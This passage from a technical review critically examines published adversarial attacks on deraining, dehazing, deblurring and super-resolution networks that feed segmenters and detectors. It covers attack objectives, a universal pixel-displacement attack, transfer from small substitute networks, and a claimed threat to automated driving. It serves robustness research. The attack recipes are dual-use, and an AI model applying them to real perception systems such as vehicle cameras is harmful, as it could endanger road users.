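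By that measure, MPRNet loses at least 36 points of mIoU under the pixel-error attack and at least 51 under the LPIPS attack. It still has the best mIoU and AP of the six under both attacks. On rainy video, the choice of derainer usually changes scores by a few points, far less than MPRNet loses under either attack.

On Rain100H, the benchmark measures only image quality. The table gives PSNR in decibels, again averaged over the four budgets.

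| Derainer | No attack | Pixel-error attack | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JORDER-E | 29.75 | 10.91 | 16.22 |
| RCDNet | 29.65 | 12.29 | 18.54 |
| MPRNet | 30.56 | 13.47 | 22.70 |
| PReNet | 29.58 | 8.82 | 11.22 |
| UMRL | 26.05 | 12.94 | 21.44 |
| RESCAN | 28.90 | 11.40 | 17.54 |

A derainer's quality on unattacked images is a poor guide to its robustness. PReNet is only 1 dB behind MPRNet on unattacked images but more than 11 dB behind under the LPIPS attack. UMRL, the weakest of the six without an attack, ranks second under both attacks. Under the pixel-error attack, JORDER-E, PReNet and RESCAN produce images that are further from the clean images than the rainy inputs were.

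Yu and colleagues conclude that derainers are more vulnerable when rain has degraded the image heavily, because a perturbation is then harder to notice. Heavy rain plausibly does hide perturbations, but the PSNR losses don't show that it makes the network itself more fragile. For five of the six derainers, the pixel-error attack lowers PSNR more on RainCityscape, where the rain is lighter. The two datasets also differ in their scenes and training images, and the derainers start from a higher PSNR on RainCityscape, so it can fall further. A proper test would vary the amount of rain on the same scenes.

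### Image quality and recognition come apart

MPRNet's PSNR is 20.10 dB under the LPIPS attack and 12.76 dB under the pixel-error attack, which correspond to typical errors of about 25 and 59 levels per colour value. Although the LPIPS attack leaves the images closer to the clean ones, SSeg segments them less accurately, with an mIoU 15 points lower. An operator who monitored PSNR would therefore wrongly rank the pixel-error attack as more damaging to segmentation.

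PSNR is also a poor guide to segmentation performance when comparing derainers under the same attack. Under the pixel-error attack, PReNet has the second-highest PSNR but the lowest mIoU. SSIM is a better guide here. PReNet has the lowest SSIM of the six derainers, at 0.486, and the two with the highest SSIM, JORDER-E and MPRNet, also have the highest mIoU. But SSIM fails as a guide for comparing attacks. MPRNet's SSIM is higher under the LPIPS attack than under the pixel-error attack (0.682 against 0.569), while its mIoU is lower.

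PSNR predicts recognition accuracy poorly even without an attacker, and SSIM isn't always better. In the detection test of *RainDancer*, the derainer with the best PSNR and SSIM came a close second in detection accuracy with both detectors.

Yu and colleagues say that the pixel-error attack does more harm to PSNR and SSIM, while the LPIPS attack does more harm to mIoU and AP. The claim about image quality holds for every derainer on both datasets, and the claim about recognition holds in nine of twelve comparisons. The exceptions are PReNet's mIoU, PReNet's AP and RESCAN's AP, which are all higher under the LPIPS attack than under the pixel-error attack.

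The most striking of these exceptions is PReNet's mIoU, which is twice as high under the LPIPS attack (22.9%) as under the pixel-error attack (11.5%). The pixel-error attack may destroy so much structure in PReNet's output that SSeg can't detect the outlines it relies on. The low SSIM is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has tested it. The two AP exceptions are only about three points each on 100 images, and the benchmark gives no error bars, so they could be due to chance. Still, the LPIPS attack clearly doesn't always harm recognition more than the pixel-error attack, so an attacker who doesn't know the perception model would do better to try both.

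### How much the derainers magnify

The PSNR scores show that MPRNet amplified the perturbation. Without an attack, its output on RainCityscape differs from the clean image by a typical error of 3.9 levels. If MPRNet had only passed the perturbation through, the error at the largest budget, 8 levels, would be at most 3.9 + 8 = 11.9 levels, and PSNR would stay near 27 dB or above. Under the pixel-error attack, PSNR averaged 12.76 dB over all four budgets, which corresponds to an error of 59 levels. At least 55 of these must come from the attack, so MPRNet must have magnified the perturbation about sevenfold or more.

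The magnification can be even larger for small perturbations. Under the LPIPS attack on RainCityscape, Yu and colleagues found about the same PSNR at every perturbation budget from 1/255 to 8/255. For MPRNet, changing each colour value in the input by at most one level must therefore have changed the output by about 20 levels.

The derainer's structure could explain this. Under the LPIPS attack, all six derainers end up between 19.0 and 20.5 dB, close to the 19.71 dB of the rainy images, so perhaps the perturbation stops them from removing the rain. For a derainer of the form f(x) = x − R(x), a tiny change in x would then make the predicted rain layer R(x) nearly vanish, and the output would change by the full strength of the rain, typically 26 levels in this dataset. A larger budget could add little, because almost all the rain would already be left in the image.

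This is a conjecture, since two images can have the same PSNR and still look different. The attacked outputs also have a slightly lower SSIM (0.64 to 0.68) than the rainy images (0.71), so they must contain some other distortion. Under the pixel-error attack, the outputs are far worse than the rainy input, so leftover rain cannot be the whole explanation.

### Why segmentation suffered more than detection

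Yu and colleagues report that the pipelines were more robust for detection than for segmentation. Under the LPIPS attack, segmentation mIoU averaged 18% and detection AP averaged 59% across the six derainers. Relative to the hardened derainer's scores, segmentation fell by about three quarters and detection by about a fifth. They don't explain the difference, which could have several causes.

The segmentation and detection scores penalize different errors. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 100 pixels tall and the detector returns a box of the same width that misses the bottom 20. The overlap is 0.8, above the common threshold of 0.5, so the detection counts as fully correct. A segmenter that labels the same strip as road loses a fifth of the pedestrian's pixels, and the strip also counts as an error for the road class. mIoU also gives every class the same weight, so if a segmenter with 19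 classes lost ten rare ones, such as poles and traffic signs, its mIoU would fall by about half, even if those classes covered only 5% of the image.

The damage measured on each task may also depend on which classes the task scores. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026), which generates realistic rain and wet surfaces, reports that training on rainy images improves segmentation mostly for ground classes such as road and sidewalk. A pedestrian detector's score doesn't cover those classes. If an attacked derainer mainly spoils large, smooth surfaces, the segmentation score would drop a lot and the detection score very little.

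Segmentation may also depend more on the derainer than detection does. When Wang and colleagues applied their video derainer to driving scenes without an attack, it recovered 52% of the performance the segmenter had lost to rain, but only 25% of what the detector had lost. A model that gains more from deraining can also lose more when deraining fails. However, the two tasks had different test sets, so the comparison is loose.

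The benchmark tests only one network for each task, so the difference in damage may arise because SSeg is a fragile segmenter or Pedestron an unusually robust detector. Testing several models for each task would separate the effect of the task from that of the network, and scoring the segmenter on pedestrians alone would show how much the other classes matter.

### The missing run without a derainer

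Yu and colleagues tested the rainy image and the attacked image only with deraining. These two runs show that attacked pipelines fail, but the attacked image might also have misled SSeg without a derainer. To tell whether the derainer adds to the damage, they would also have needed to test both images without deraining.

The perturbation is less likely to have damaged SSeg directly, because it was designed to disturb the derainer's output. For SSeg, it may be little more than noise of at most 8 levels per pixel, with most of its effects cancelling out. The changes in the derained image are several times larger, so magnification by the derainer is a more plausible cause of the damage, although only running SSeg on x + δ could confirm it.

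The same run would help test whether the LPIPS attack only leaves the rain in place. *Rain Beyond Streaks* also compares segmenters on several kinds of artificial rain. On Cityscapes-Rain, a set of street scenes, they score about as well as in clear weather. If the rain in Yu and colleagues' test set affected SSeg as little, leftover rain could not explain an mIoU of 10% to 25%, and the other distortions would have to be responsible.

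Three of the four runs come from Jiao, Chu and colleagues (2023), whose paper *PEARL* is about defending derainers. They added artificial rain to Cityscapes street scenes and used PSPNet as the segmenter. They also used a different kind of attack, which, according to their formula, maximises the segmenter's own loss on the rainy image and does not take the derainer into account. The table gives the results for a budget of 8/255. BIM is closely related to PGD, and CW has a different objective.

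| Attack | mIoU (%), no derainer | mIoU (%), with derainer | PSNR (dB) of derained image |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, 3 steps | 2.8 | 9.3 | 29.46 |
| BIM, 5 steps | 2.5 | 3.8 | 28.83 |
| BIM, 10 steps | 2.4 | 1.9 | 28.24 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 2.4 | 1.9 | 28.25 |
| CW | 1.8 | 3.1 | 28.83 |

On rainy images without an attack, the pipeline with the derainer had an mIoU of 37.5% and a PSNR of 31.41 dB. The ten-step PGD attack lowered PSNR by only 3 dB, so the derainer must still have removed most of the rain, but mIoU fell to 1.9%. The share of correctly labelled pixels also fell, from 97% to 13%, so the failure here clearly goes beyond a few rare classes.

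The drop in PSNR from 31.41 to 28.25 dB is consistent with the derainer passing the perturbation through at about its original size. If the attack's effect is unrelated to the derainer's usual errors, the drop corresponds to an additional change of about 7 pixel levels, and the attacker could add up to 8. PSPNet also fails without a derainer, so its own sensitivity accounts for the damage to segmentation.

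The derainer somewhat reduces the damage from the weakest attack, where mIoU is 9.3% with the derainer and 2.8% without it. Jiao and colleagues also say that deraining gives some protection at a budget of 4/255. For the ten-step attacks, the scores are too low to tell whether the derainer helps or hurts. If road covers a third of the image, a segmenter that labels every pixel as road has an mIoU of about 1.8% over 19 classes. A weaker attack that left mIoU near the middle of its range would be much more informative. The missing fourth run, with rain but no attack or derainer, would show how much deraining helps when there is no attack.

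The two experiments suggest that an attacker can mislead a deraining pipeline in two ways. The derainer amplifies a perturbation aimed at it, which visibly damages the image, while a perturbation aimed at the segmenter reaches it in an image that still has a good PSNR. An attack computed through both networks could combine the two methods.

### Artificial rain, full knowledge and newer derainers

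All the recognition scores come from artificial rain. Yu and colleagues also show attacked photographs of real rain, but only as visual examples, because a real rainy scene has no exact clean reference for PSNR. They tested each derainer on the kind of rain it had been trained on. *Cross-Scenario Deraining Adaptation with Unpaired Data* found that most derainers do worse on unfamiliar rain, so on a real street their scores would be lower even before an attack. It is unknown whether an attack would then lower the scores more or less than it did in these tests.

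A test set of 100 images is large enough to show a fall of 40 or 50 points in mIoU, but not to rank derainers that differ by two or three points. The images are also only 512 × 256 pixels, a sixteenth of the pixels in an original Cityscapes frame, so a pedestrian 80 pixels tall in the original is 20 pixels tall in the test image. Both the attack and the detector might behave differently at full resolution.

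Assuming that an attacker knows everything about the derainer and controls every pixel value is the right way to find out how badly a derainer can fail. An operator can't use the same assumptions to judge how likely such a failure is, because few outsiders would have that knowledge or control.

Agnihotri, Grabinski and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Aliases*, repeated the image-quality part of the test on Restormer, a transformer network newer than the six in the benchmark. They used PGD and CosPGD, a variant designed for networks that predict a value for every pixel, with a budget of about 8/255. Under attack, Restormer removed too little of the rain and left visible drops in the image. This fits the idea that a perturbation can stop a network from deraining, and shows that the weakness isn't limited to older convolutional networks. But they ran no segmenter or detector, so the effect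 on recognition is still unknown for Restormer.

Their results also suggest that 20 steps may not be enough to find the worst case. In a deblurring test, Restormer's PSNR under CosPGD was 11.36 dB after 5 steps, 9.05 dB after 10 and 7.59 dB after 20, so it was still falling when the attack stopped. If derainers behave the same way, a longer attack would lower the benchmark's scores further.

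## Attacks on deraining with narrower aims

The attacks in the deraining benchmark change the whole rainy image and succeed if they cause any large change in the derained image. An attacker may want something more specific, such as making one cyclist disappear or producing a derained image that doesn't arouse suspicion. Yu and colleagues describe four such attacks. All four require the derainer's weights and control over pixel values in the image file, but not the segmenter's weights.

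They show each attack on one RainCityscape image with a budget of 4/255, for both MPRNet and their hardened derainer. They give no mIoU or success rate for the four attacks and refer to a supplement for more pictures. One picture is enough to show that an attack can work, but not how often it works or whether the case was typical or the best of many.

### Making a cyclist look like the road

In the object-sensitive attack, the attacker picks a patch S around an object and a patch T of the same size elsewhere in the image, such as a piece of road. The attacker then looks for the δ within the budget that maximises

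−LPIPS( f(x + δ)_S , f(x)_T )

The subscripts mean that LPIPS compares only the parts of the derained images inside the two patches. Because of the minus sign, the attack makes the features of the derained object as similar as possible to those of the derained road. The attacker sets δ to zero outside S, so only the pixels around the object change.

In the example, SSeg labelled a person riding a bicycle as ground after MPRNet derained the attacked image. The same attack failed on the hardened derainer. The attacker had to know where the cyclist was, but needed no labels and no information about SSeg. The attack relies on SSeg giving the same label to patches with similar LPIPS features. The objective does not keep the cyclist visible to people, so a viewer might notice that something is wrong.

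As written, the formula optimises δ over the whole image and then deletes the part outside S. This deletion can weaken the attack, because a derainer also uses the pixels around a patch to restore it. Keeping δ inside S during the optimisation would probably work better.

Such an attack would barely change the benchmark's averages. A cyclist 20 pixels wide and 40 pixels tall covers 800 of the 131,072 pixels in a RainCityscape image, so losing the cyclist lowers the share of correctly labelled pixels by 0.6 points. A better measure would be the share of chosen objects that disappear while the rest of the image keeps its labels.

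### Hiding the perturbation in the rain

The rain-region attack maximises

D( f(x), f(x + δ ∘ M) )

where M is a mask with the value 1 on rain streaks and 0 elsewhere, and ∘ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The distance D is the same as in the full-image attacks. The streaks stay where they are, unlike in attacks that compute the rain itself, and only their pixel values change slightly. Yu and colleagues reason that people are less likely to notice a perturbation there. Their example shows that the hardened derainer withstood this attack better than MPRNet.

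The attacker must know which pixels contain rain. Anyone who adds artificial rain to an image has the streak layer, but in a real photograph the attacker has to estimate it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Single Image Reflection Removal Against Adversarial Attacks*, faced the same problem with reflections in glass. They compared the input with the restorer's own output and set

M = 1 where |f(x) − x| > θ

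for a chosen threshold θ. This needs no clean image, and it should work for a derainer too, although a weak derainer would miss some streaks.

If rain streaks cover a quarter of the image and the pipeline is equally sensitive everywhere, the first-order formula predicts that an attack restricted to the streaks has a quarter of the effect of one on the whole image. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 inside the streaks would make up for this, as long as the rain still hides the larger change. At 4/255 the perturbation is hard to see anywhere, so the example is weak evidence of how much the rain helps to hide it.

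A derainer may also be unusually sensitive where it detects rain. Song and colleagues' design could test this, because they attacked the reflections, the rest of the image and the whole image separately, using pixel error and LPIPS for each. But they measured only PSNR and SSIM, so testing recognition would require adding a perception model.

### A derained picture that looks right

The hidden attack, which Yu and colleagues call unnoticeable, maximises

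LPIPS( f(x + δ), f(x) ) − λ · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂

The first term rewards a change in the features of the derained image, and the second penalises a change in its pixel values. With λ = 0 this is the ordinary LPIPS attack. A larger λ favours perturbations that alter the features while changing the pixels less. In the example, Yu and colleagues find the output of both derainers visually pleasing, but SSeg segments the hardened derainer's output much better than MPRNet's.

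Yu and colleagues do not state the value of λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. A RainCityscape image has 393,216 colour values. If these are scaled from 0 to 1, changing all of them by one level (1/255) makes the norm in the second term about 2.5, while LPIPS usually lies between 0 and 1. The penalty for this change would outweigh any gain in LPIPS if λ were 1, but would be only 0.025 if λ were 0.01.

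The choice of distances is also odd. LPIPS was designed to match people's judgements of how similar two images look, and it does so better than pixel error. Yet the hidden attack uses LPIPS to represent the segmenter and pixel error to represent the human viewer. It could therefore favour changes that are small in pixel error but easy for people to notice. The example suggests that this need not happen, but only a test with viewers could show how often the attack goes unnoticed. An attacker who had SSeg's weights could serve both aims better by using the segmenter's own loss in the first term and LPIPS in the penalty.

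### Making the derainer leave the rain in place

The input-close attack maximises

−‖f(x + δ) − x‖₂

so the ideal result for the attacker is a derainer that returns the rainy image. If the derainer subtracts a predicted rain layer R, the difference inside the norm equals δ − R(x + δ). Since δ is tiny, the attacker has to make the predicted rain almost vanish. This attack requires no information at all about the perception model.

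Running the input-close attack on the same 100 images and comparing SSeg's scores with the benchmark's results under the LPIPS attack would also show how much of the damage leftover rain could explain. Yu and colleagues report only that their hardened derainer could handle the input-close attack.

Even a perfect input-close attack can do only limited harm, because the perception model then receives the image it would have received without a derainer. In the *RainDancer* comparison, that would lower ENet's mIoU by 13 to 19 points, far less than MPRNet's pipeline lost under the LPIPS attack.

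### One distortion for every image

Yu and colleagues compute a new perturbation δ for each image. In *Potential Auto-driving Threat*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced the universal rain-removal attack, which uses one perturbation for all images and moves pixels instead of adding values to them.

The perturbation is a flow field, which holds two numbers for each pixel position. They give the vertical and horizontal distance to the point from which the pixel takes its new value. If this point (u, v) lies between pixels, the new value is a weighted average of the four pixels around it:

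new value = Σ_q p_q · (1 − |u − u_q|) · (1 − |v − v_q|)

Here p_q is the value of neighbour q, and (u_q, v_q) is its position. Suppose a kerb pixel has the value 100 and the pixel to its right has the value 60. A shift of 0.3 pixels to the right gives 0.7 · 100 + 0.3 · 60 = 88, a change of 12 levels, which is more than any budget in the benchmark allows. The same shift in an evenly grey sky changes nothing. A budget ε therefore can't describe the strength of this attack, which acts mainly on edges and textures.

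A second network, the generator, produces the field from random numbers. Its last layer keeps every entry between 0 and 1. During training, the field distorts rainy images x into images x′, and the derainer RainCCN processes both versions. Training then adjusts the generator to reduce

SSIM( f(x′), f(x) ) + 0.1 · SSIM( f(x′), B )

where B is the clear image. The first term pushes the attacked result away from the normal derained image, and the second pushes it away from the true scene. The attacker needs RainCCN's weights and pairs of rainy and clear images for this stage. Afterwards, the attacker can apply the finished field to new images without computing gradients. On the researchers' workstation, attacking 16 images took 0.23 seconds.

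It is unclear how far the field moves the pixels. In the journal version of *Potential auto-driving threat*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) add the field's entries directly to the pixel positions, so no shift exceeds one pixel in either direction. The 2022 version first multiplies the entries by the image's height or width minus one, so an entry of 0.01 would mean a shift of about 7 pixels in an image with 720 rows. Yet both versions report the same scores for RainCCN. The loss has no term that keeps the distortion small, although Hu and colleagues took the method from an earlier attack on classifiers that they describe as having one.

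Hu and colleagues say that people cannot tell whether a rainy image has been attacked. They support this with example images but describe no test with viewers. They also show that the attack barely changes the distribution of pixel values in an image. This is weak evidence, because shuffling all the pixels at random would destroy the picture without changing that distribution.

### Tests on two derainers

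Hu and colleagues trained and tested RainCCN on RainDS, a dataset with 1,000 real photographs. In the journal version, they also applied the field computed for RainCCN to a second derainer, DerainRLNet. As a control, they used random fields from an untrained generator.

They then ran Tencent's online scene recognition service and the object detector YOLOv5 on the derained images. The "identify error" is the number of labels a model gives to only one of the derained and clear images, divided by the number of labels it gives to the derained image. If the clear image yields "car, road, tree" and the derained image yields "car, road, fountain", then "tree" and "fountain" each appear in only one set, and the error is 2/3. The model's labels for the clear image count as correct even if they are wrong.

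| | RainCCN: no attack | Random field | Computed field | DerainRLNet: no attack | Random field | Computed field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| PSNR (dB) | 27.13 | 22.53 | 19.96 | 19.98 | 18.15 | 17.21 |
| Identify error, Tencent | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Identify error, YOLOv5 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The computed field lowers RainCCN's SSIM by 0.18 more than a random field does. This is the best evidence that a universal attack on a derainer is possible, since the generator was not trained on the test images. The attack transfers weakly to DerainRLNet, whose SSIM is only 0.02 lower than under a random field.

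Distortion does considerable damage even without optimisation. For RainCCN, the random field accounts for 4.6 of the 7.2 dB lost in PSNR. Part of this loss may not reflect worse deraining. If the field shifts the whole scene by half a pixel, a perfect derainer would return a clean image with the same shift. PSNR and SSIM would then be lower because each edge would be compared with the wrong pixels. Distorting the clear image with the same field before the comparison would remove this effect.

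### What the vision models add

The attack raises the Tencent model's identify error from 0.12 to 0.23, so most of its scene labels still agree with those for the clear image. Hu and colleagues describe this relative rise as a 91.7% reduction in the model's ability to recognise scenes. A random field already raises the error to 0.20, so computing the field adds only 0.03. Most of the harm to scene recognition therefore comes from distortion in general, and there is little sign that the attack exploits a weakness specific to the derainer.

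The Tencent model's confidence falls much more, from 0.87 to 0.45, but a random field again causes most of the drop, lowering it to 0.51. These figures are also hard to interpret because the published formula takes the difference in confidence between the derained and clear images. It should therefore give 0 for the clear image, but the results show 1.

YOLOv5's error changes less. With RainCCN, it rises from 0.05 to 0.09. With DerainRLNet, it falls from 0.12 to 0.08, so the attack brings the detector's output closer to its output on clear images. Hu and colleagues give no error bars, and such small differences may be due to chance, but the results don't support their statement that YOLOv5 shows a similar trend to the Tencent model.

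Like the deraining benchmark, the experiment did not test either model on the attacked images without a derainer. It therefore shows that the computed field damages derained images, but not that a derainer makes recognition more vulnerable to the field.

### The claim about automated driving

Hu and colleagues present the attack as a threat to automated vehicles and write that others could carry it out in the real world, but they acknowledge that they have no real-world example because they lacked the hardware. In their scenario, the disturbance enters the image while the camera records it or afterwards. An attacker who can alter every frame inside a vehicle has many simpler ways to mislead its vision system, so a disturbance in front of the sensor is the more interesting case.

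A universal field has a practical advantage because it doesn't depend on the scene. A distorting film on the lens could in principle produce it without any computation during the drive. Hu and colleagues don't test such a film, which would have to bend light differently for each pixel and stay precisely aligned with the sensor. The camera's own processing would then alter the result before it reached the derainer.

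Hu and colleagues' experiments are also far from real driving. They tested single photographs, without video, tracking or vehicle control, but a car that misses a pedestrian in one frame may detect them in the next. They call for rain datasets from natural driving in future work. The Tencent model recognises scenes, which is less relevant to braking or steering than detecting objects, and the attack barely affected the object detector. Random distortion alone made the derained images much worse, so the attack could still be useful as a warning about faulty cameras. Hu and colleagues suggest this use too, but they don't compare their fields with the distortion from a real damaged sensor.

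The table lists the five attacks, with the four from Yu and colleagues first.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker optimises | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-sensitive | Pixel values around one object | Similarity in LPIPS between the derained object and another patch | One example: SSeg labels a cyclist as ground |
| Rain-region | Pixel values on the rain streaks | Change in the derained image | One example, no scores |
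| Hidden | Pixel values anywhere | Large change in LPIPS with little pixel error | One example, no scores |
| Input-close | Pixel values anywhere | Similarity between the derained image and the rainy input | One example, no scores |
| Universal rain-removal | Pixel positions, in the same way for every image | Low SSIM to the normal derained image and to the clear image | PSNR and SSIM for two derainers; label changes and confidence for two vision models |

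## Experiments on super-resolution, dehazing, deblurring and underwater enhancement

Researchers have also attacked several other kinds of restoration models, in some cases years before the work on deraining. Most measured only the damage to the restored image. A few also ran a classifier or segmenter on it, and their results are the most relevant to pipelines that pass restored images to a vision model.

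### Attacks scored by a later vision model

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *When deep fool meets deep prior*, computed changes to low-resolution images that would disrupt classification, captioning or style transfer (redrawing one image in the style of another) once a super-resolution network had enlarged the images. They also wanted the attack to stay hidden until the images were enlarged, so the low-resolution versions had to remain about as usable as before.

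For a classifier, one way to write this aim is to maximise

ℓ(f(x + δ)) − λ · ℓ(x + δ)

where ℓ is the classifier's loss and λ is the penalty for disturbing the low-resolution image. If the attack succeeds, the classifier still recognises a dog in the small picture but sees something else in the enlarged one.

This design includes a run without a restorer, which Yu and colleagues' benchmark lacked, so it can show when a restorer turns a harmless change into a harmful one. Yin and colleagues concluded that super-resolution is vulnerable to such attacks and can put the whole system at risk. Their result is evidence that the attack was possible in 2018, but it is weak evidence about today's networks.

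An attacker may not need to know anything about the restorer. Rajabi, Abbasi and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Images Against Super-Resolution Convolutional Neural Networks for Free* that perturbations computed for image classifiers can survive super-resolution. They were concerned about privacy, because super-resolution can help automated classifiers analyse low-resolution pictures. The "attacker" may therefore be someone who wants to keep a photograph from being classified. The perturbation is already harmful before restoration, as in the attacks on PSPNet, whereas Yin and colleagues' perturbation becomes harmful only through restoration.

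Gui, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Image Dehazing Models by First Order Gradient*, tested segmentation after dehazing. They used Foggy-City, a set of street scenes with artificial fog, and SegFormer, a segmenter trained on the clear versions. Attacking the dehazers with a budget of 4/255 made the segmentation worse. They plot mIoU and average per-class accuracy but don't give the values. Like Yu and colleagues, they left out the run without a restorer.

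### Four objectives for attacking a dehazer

Gui and colleagues measured image quality in much more detail, on six datasets. Their main attack, which they used in the segmentation test, maximises the squared pixel error between f(x + δ) and f(x). A second version replaces f(x) with the true clear image. The haze-mask attack changes only pixels where the dehazer removes more haze than average, and the haze-preserving attack pushes the output towards the hazy input. These last two correspond to the rain-region and input-close attacks on derainers, for which Yu and colleagues gave only one example each.

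The table shows PSNR in decibels on Foggy-City. Each attack took ten steps of 2/255, and the random noise was uniform between −8 and 8 levels.

| Dehazer | No attack | Random noise, 8/255 | Main attack, 2/255 | Main attack, 4/255 | Main attack, 8/255 | Haze-mask, 8/255 | Haze-preserving, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4KDehazing | 31.5 | 21.1 | 15.6 | 13.5 | 12.4 | 13.8 | 14.9 |
| DM2FNet | 32.6 | 25.1 | 16.0 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
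| FFANet | 35.1 | 16.8 | 14.8 | 13.3 | 9.7 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| GCANet | 31.5 | 25.3 | 14.9 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 13.0 | 15.7 |
| GridDehazeNet | 30.5 | 17.2 | 15.3 | 14.3 | 12.9 | 14.2 | 14.9 |
| MSBDN | 30.4 | 26.1 | 15.8 | 12.9 | 11.1 | 13.0 | 14.9 |

The haze-preserving attack brings the PSNR of five of the six dehazers to almost exactly 14.9 dB. This is probably close to the PSNR of the foggy images themselves, because any dehazer that returned its input unchanged would get that score, whatever its design. If so, the main attack at 4/255 leaves every dehazer's output with a larger pixel error than the foggy image had, and an operator would get a more accurate image by that measure with the dehazer switched off.

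The haze-mask attack at 8/255 does about as much damage as the main attack on the whole image at 4/255; the results differ by less than 1 dB. A larger budget can make up for a smaller area, as the first-order formula predicted for rain streaks. An attacker can therefore confine the changes to thick haze, where they may be harder to see.

Knowing the true clear image barely helps the attacker. At 8/255 on Foggy-City, this knowledge changed the resulting PSNR by less than 0.5 dB for every dehazer. This makes the attack more realistic, because an attacker in practice would not have that image.

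Random noise also does a lot of harm to some of the dehazers, lowering PSNR by 18 dB for FFANet and 13 dB for GridDehazeNet. The noise is no larger than the attacker's change and isn't tailored to these networks. Gui and colleagues say that noise does much less damage than the haze-preserving attack on all their datasets, but on I-HAZE and O-HAZE it lowered GridDehazeNet's PSNR slightly more than the attack did. A dehazer this sensitive to noise could fail in ordinary sensor noise, without an attacker.

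Gui and colleagues also tried an attack on SSIM. With a budget of 8/255 on Foggy-City, it lowered MSBDN's SSIM to 0.248, compared with 0.491 under the main attack, but left PSNR about 3 dB higher. Since SSIM measures local structure, this attack might harm segmentation more, but they ran SegFormer only under the pixel-error attack.

### Turning one picture into another

Targeted attacks make a restorer produce an image that the attacker has chosen. Instead of maximising an error, the attacker minimises

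‖f(x + δ) − x*‖₂

where x* is the chosen image. Gandikota and colleagues tried this on the two deblurring networks that receive the exact blur as an input, the Wiener network and the gradient-descent network, and on two that receive only the blurred image. The latter two, MPRNet and DeblurGANv2, are called blind deblurrers. The table gives PSNR on faces for a budget of 4/255.

| Network | Type | No attack | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack: match with true face | Targeted attack: match with chosen image |
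|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPRNet | Blind | 26.8 | 11.3 | 9.8 | 26.8 |
| DeblurGANv2 | Blind | 27.1 | 5.7 | 10.3 | 20.6 |
| Wiener network | Knows the blur | 22.9 | 11.7 | 19.3 | 11.3 |
| Gradient-descent network | Knows the blur | 27.0 | 24.1 | 24.6 | 10.2 |

Under the targeted attack, MPRNet's output matched the attacker's chosen image as closely as its normal output matched the true face. In the examples, the attack turned a woman into a baby and an elephant into a tiger. It could not change images so completely on the non-blind networks, which are given the blur, even with larger perturbations. Changing the "30" on a speed-limit sign to "90" was easier. This worked on both blind networks with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and clearly worked on the Wiener network at 12/255, while the gradient-descent network's output barely showed the new digit.

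Gandikota and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the task, since many combinations of scene and blur can produce the same blurred image. But the two blind networks, unlike the other two, had also trained without added noise, so the test can't show which factor matters more. The test was also small, with five faces, five other pictures and eight blurs. Gandikota and colleagues found similar weaknesses on images from the blind networks' own test sets, so unfamiliar blur does not explain the result.

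This ranking is the opposite of what the deraining experiments might suggest. MPRNet kept the best segmentation and detection scores of the six derainers under attack, but it was easy to control as a deblurrer. This is not a direct comparison, because the two versions have different weights and the deblurring attacks took 250 or 500 steps instead of 20. Still, an operator can't assume that a network that resists attacks on one restoration task will resist them on another.

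*Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) had earlier shown targeted attacks on super-resolution with a budget of 16/255. One attack on the network 4PP-EUSR altered a video frame of a man with open eyes, using the next frame, where his eyes are half closed, as the target. The output showed half-closed eyes, and 10 of 20 observers judged them closed. In another attack, on a photograph of a scorecard, ESRGAN's output showed an 87 as an 89, and all 20 observers read 89.

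The eye result is ambiguous because Choi and colleagues don't report how many observers would have called the eyes closed without an attack. The scorecard result is much clearer. They didn't run a text-recognition model on it, but one that reads as well as a person would also read 89. The attack on GFPGAN's faces is better evidence about the effect on vision models, because a classifier scored it.

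### How much super-resolution magnifies

Choi and colleagues measured image quality in the rest of their experiments. They attacked eight networks that enlarge images fourfold, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 32/255. They computed PSNR between the attacked output, f(x + δ), and the normal output, f(x), so it measures the change caused by the attack, not the network's usual errors.

On the five images of the Set5 dataset, with an attack budget of 8/255, the PSNR between the attacked and original inputs to the network EDSR was 41.37 dB. The PSNR between the corresponding outputs was 17.05 dB. This difference of 24.3 dB means that EDSR amplified the attack's changes by a factor of about 16, from a typical change of about 2 levels per colour value in the input to about 36 levels in the output.

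The attack also used little of its perturbation budget, ε. Choi and colleagues took 50 steps of ε/50 each, so a pixel's change could reach ε only if its gradient kept the same sign at every step. Larger steps might have done more damage.

The next table gives results for 100 photographs from the BSD100 dataset, again at 8/255. The last column shows the effect of the most damaging perturbation computed on one of the other seven networks.

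| Network | Weights (millions) | PSNR, own perturbation | PSNR, worst perturbation from another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDSR | 43.1 | 16.1 | 24.1 |
| EDSR-baseline | 1.5 | 19.2 | 26.1 |
| RCAN | 15.6 | 15.9 | 23.7 |
| 4PP-EUSR | 6.3 | 15.0 | 21.2 |
| ESRGAN | 16.7 | 9.6 | 15.2 |
| RRDB | 16.7 | 14.6 | 22.2 |
| CARN | 1.1 | 19.4 | 26.8 |
| CARN-M | 0.3 | 26.7 | 33.5 |

ESRGAN and RRDB have the same structure, but only ESRGAN was trained with an adversarial loss to produce realistic textures. Under attack, its PSNR is 5 dB lower than RRDB's. This agrees with Ohayon and colleagues' theorem, but the training method could also explain the difference, as it could in their own test.

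Most perturbations transfer between networks to some extent. For each network, the most damaging perturbation made for a different network came from CARN or EDSR-baseline, which are among the smallest. An attacker who can't inspect the restorer might therefore do best by using a small network as a substitute. ESRGAN is so fragile that perturbations made for other networks harm it more than EDSR-baseline's own perturbation harms EDSR-baseline. Choi and colleagues didn't test random noise of the same size, which might also harm ESRGAN.

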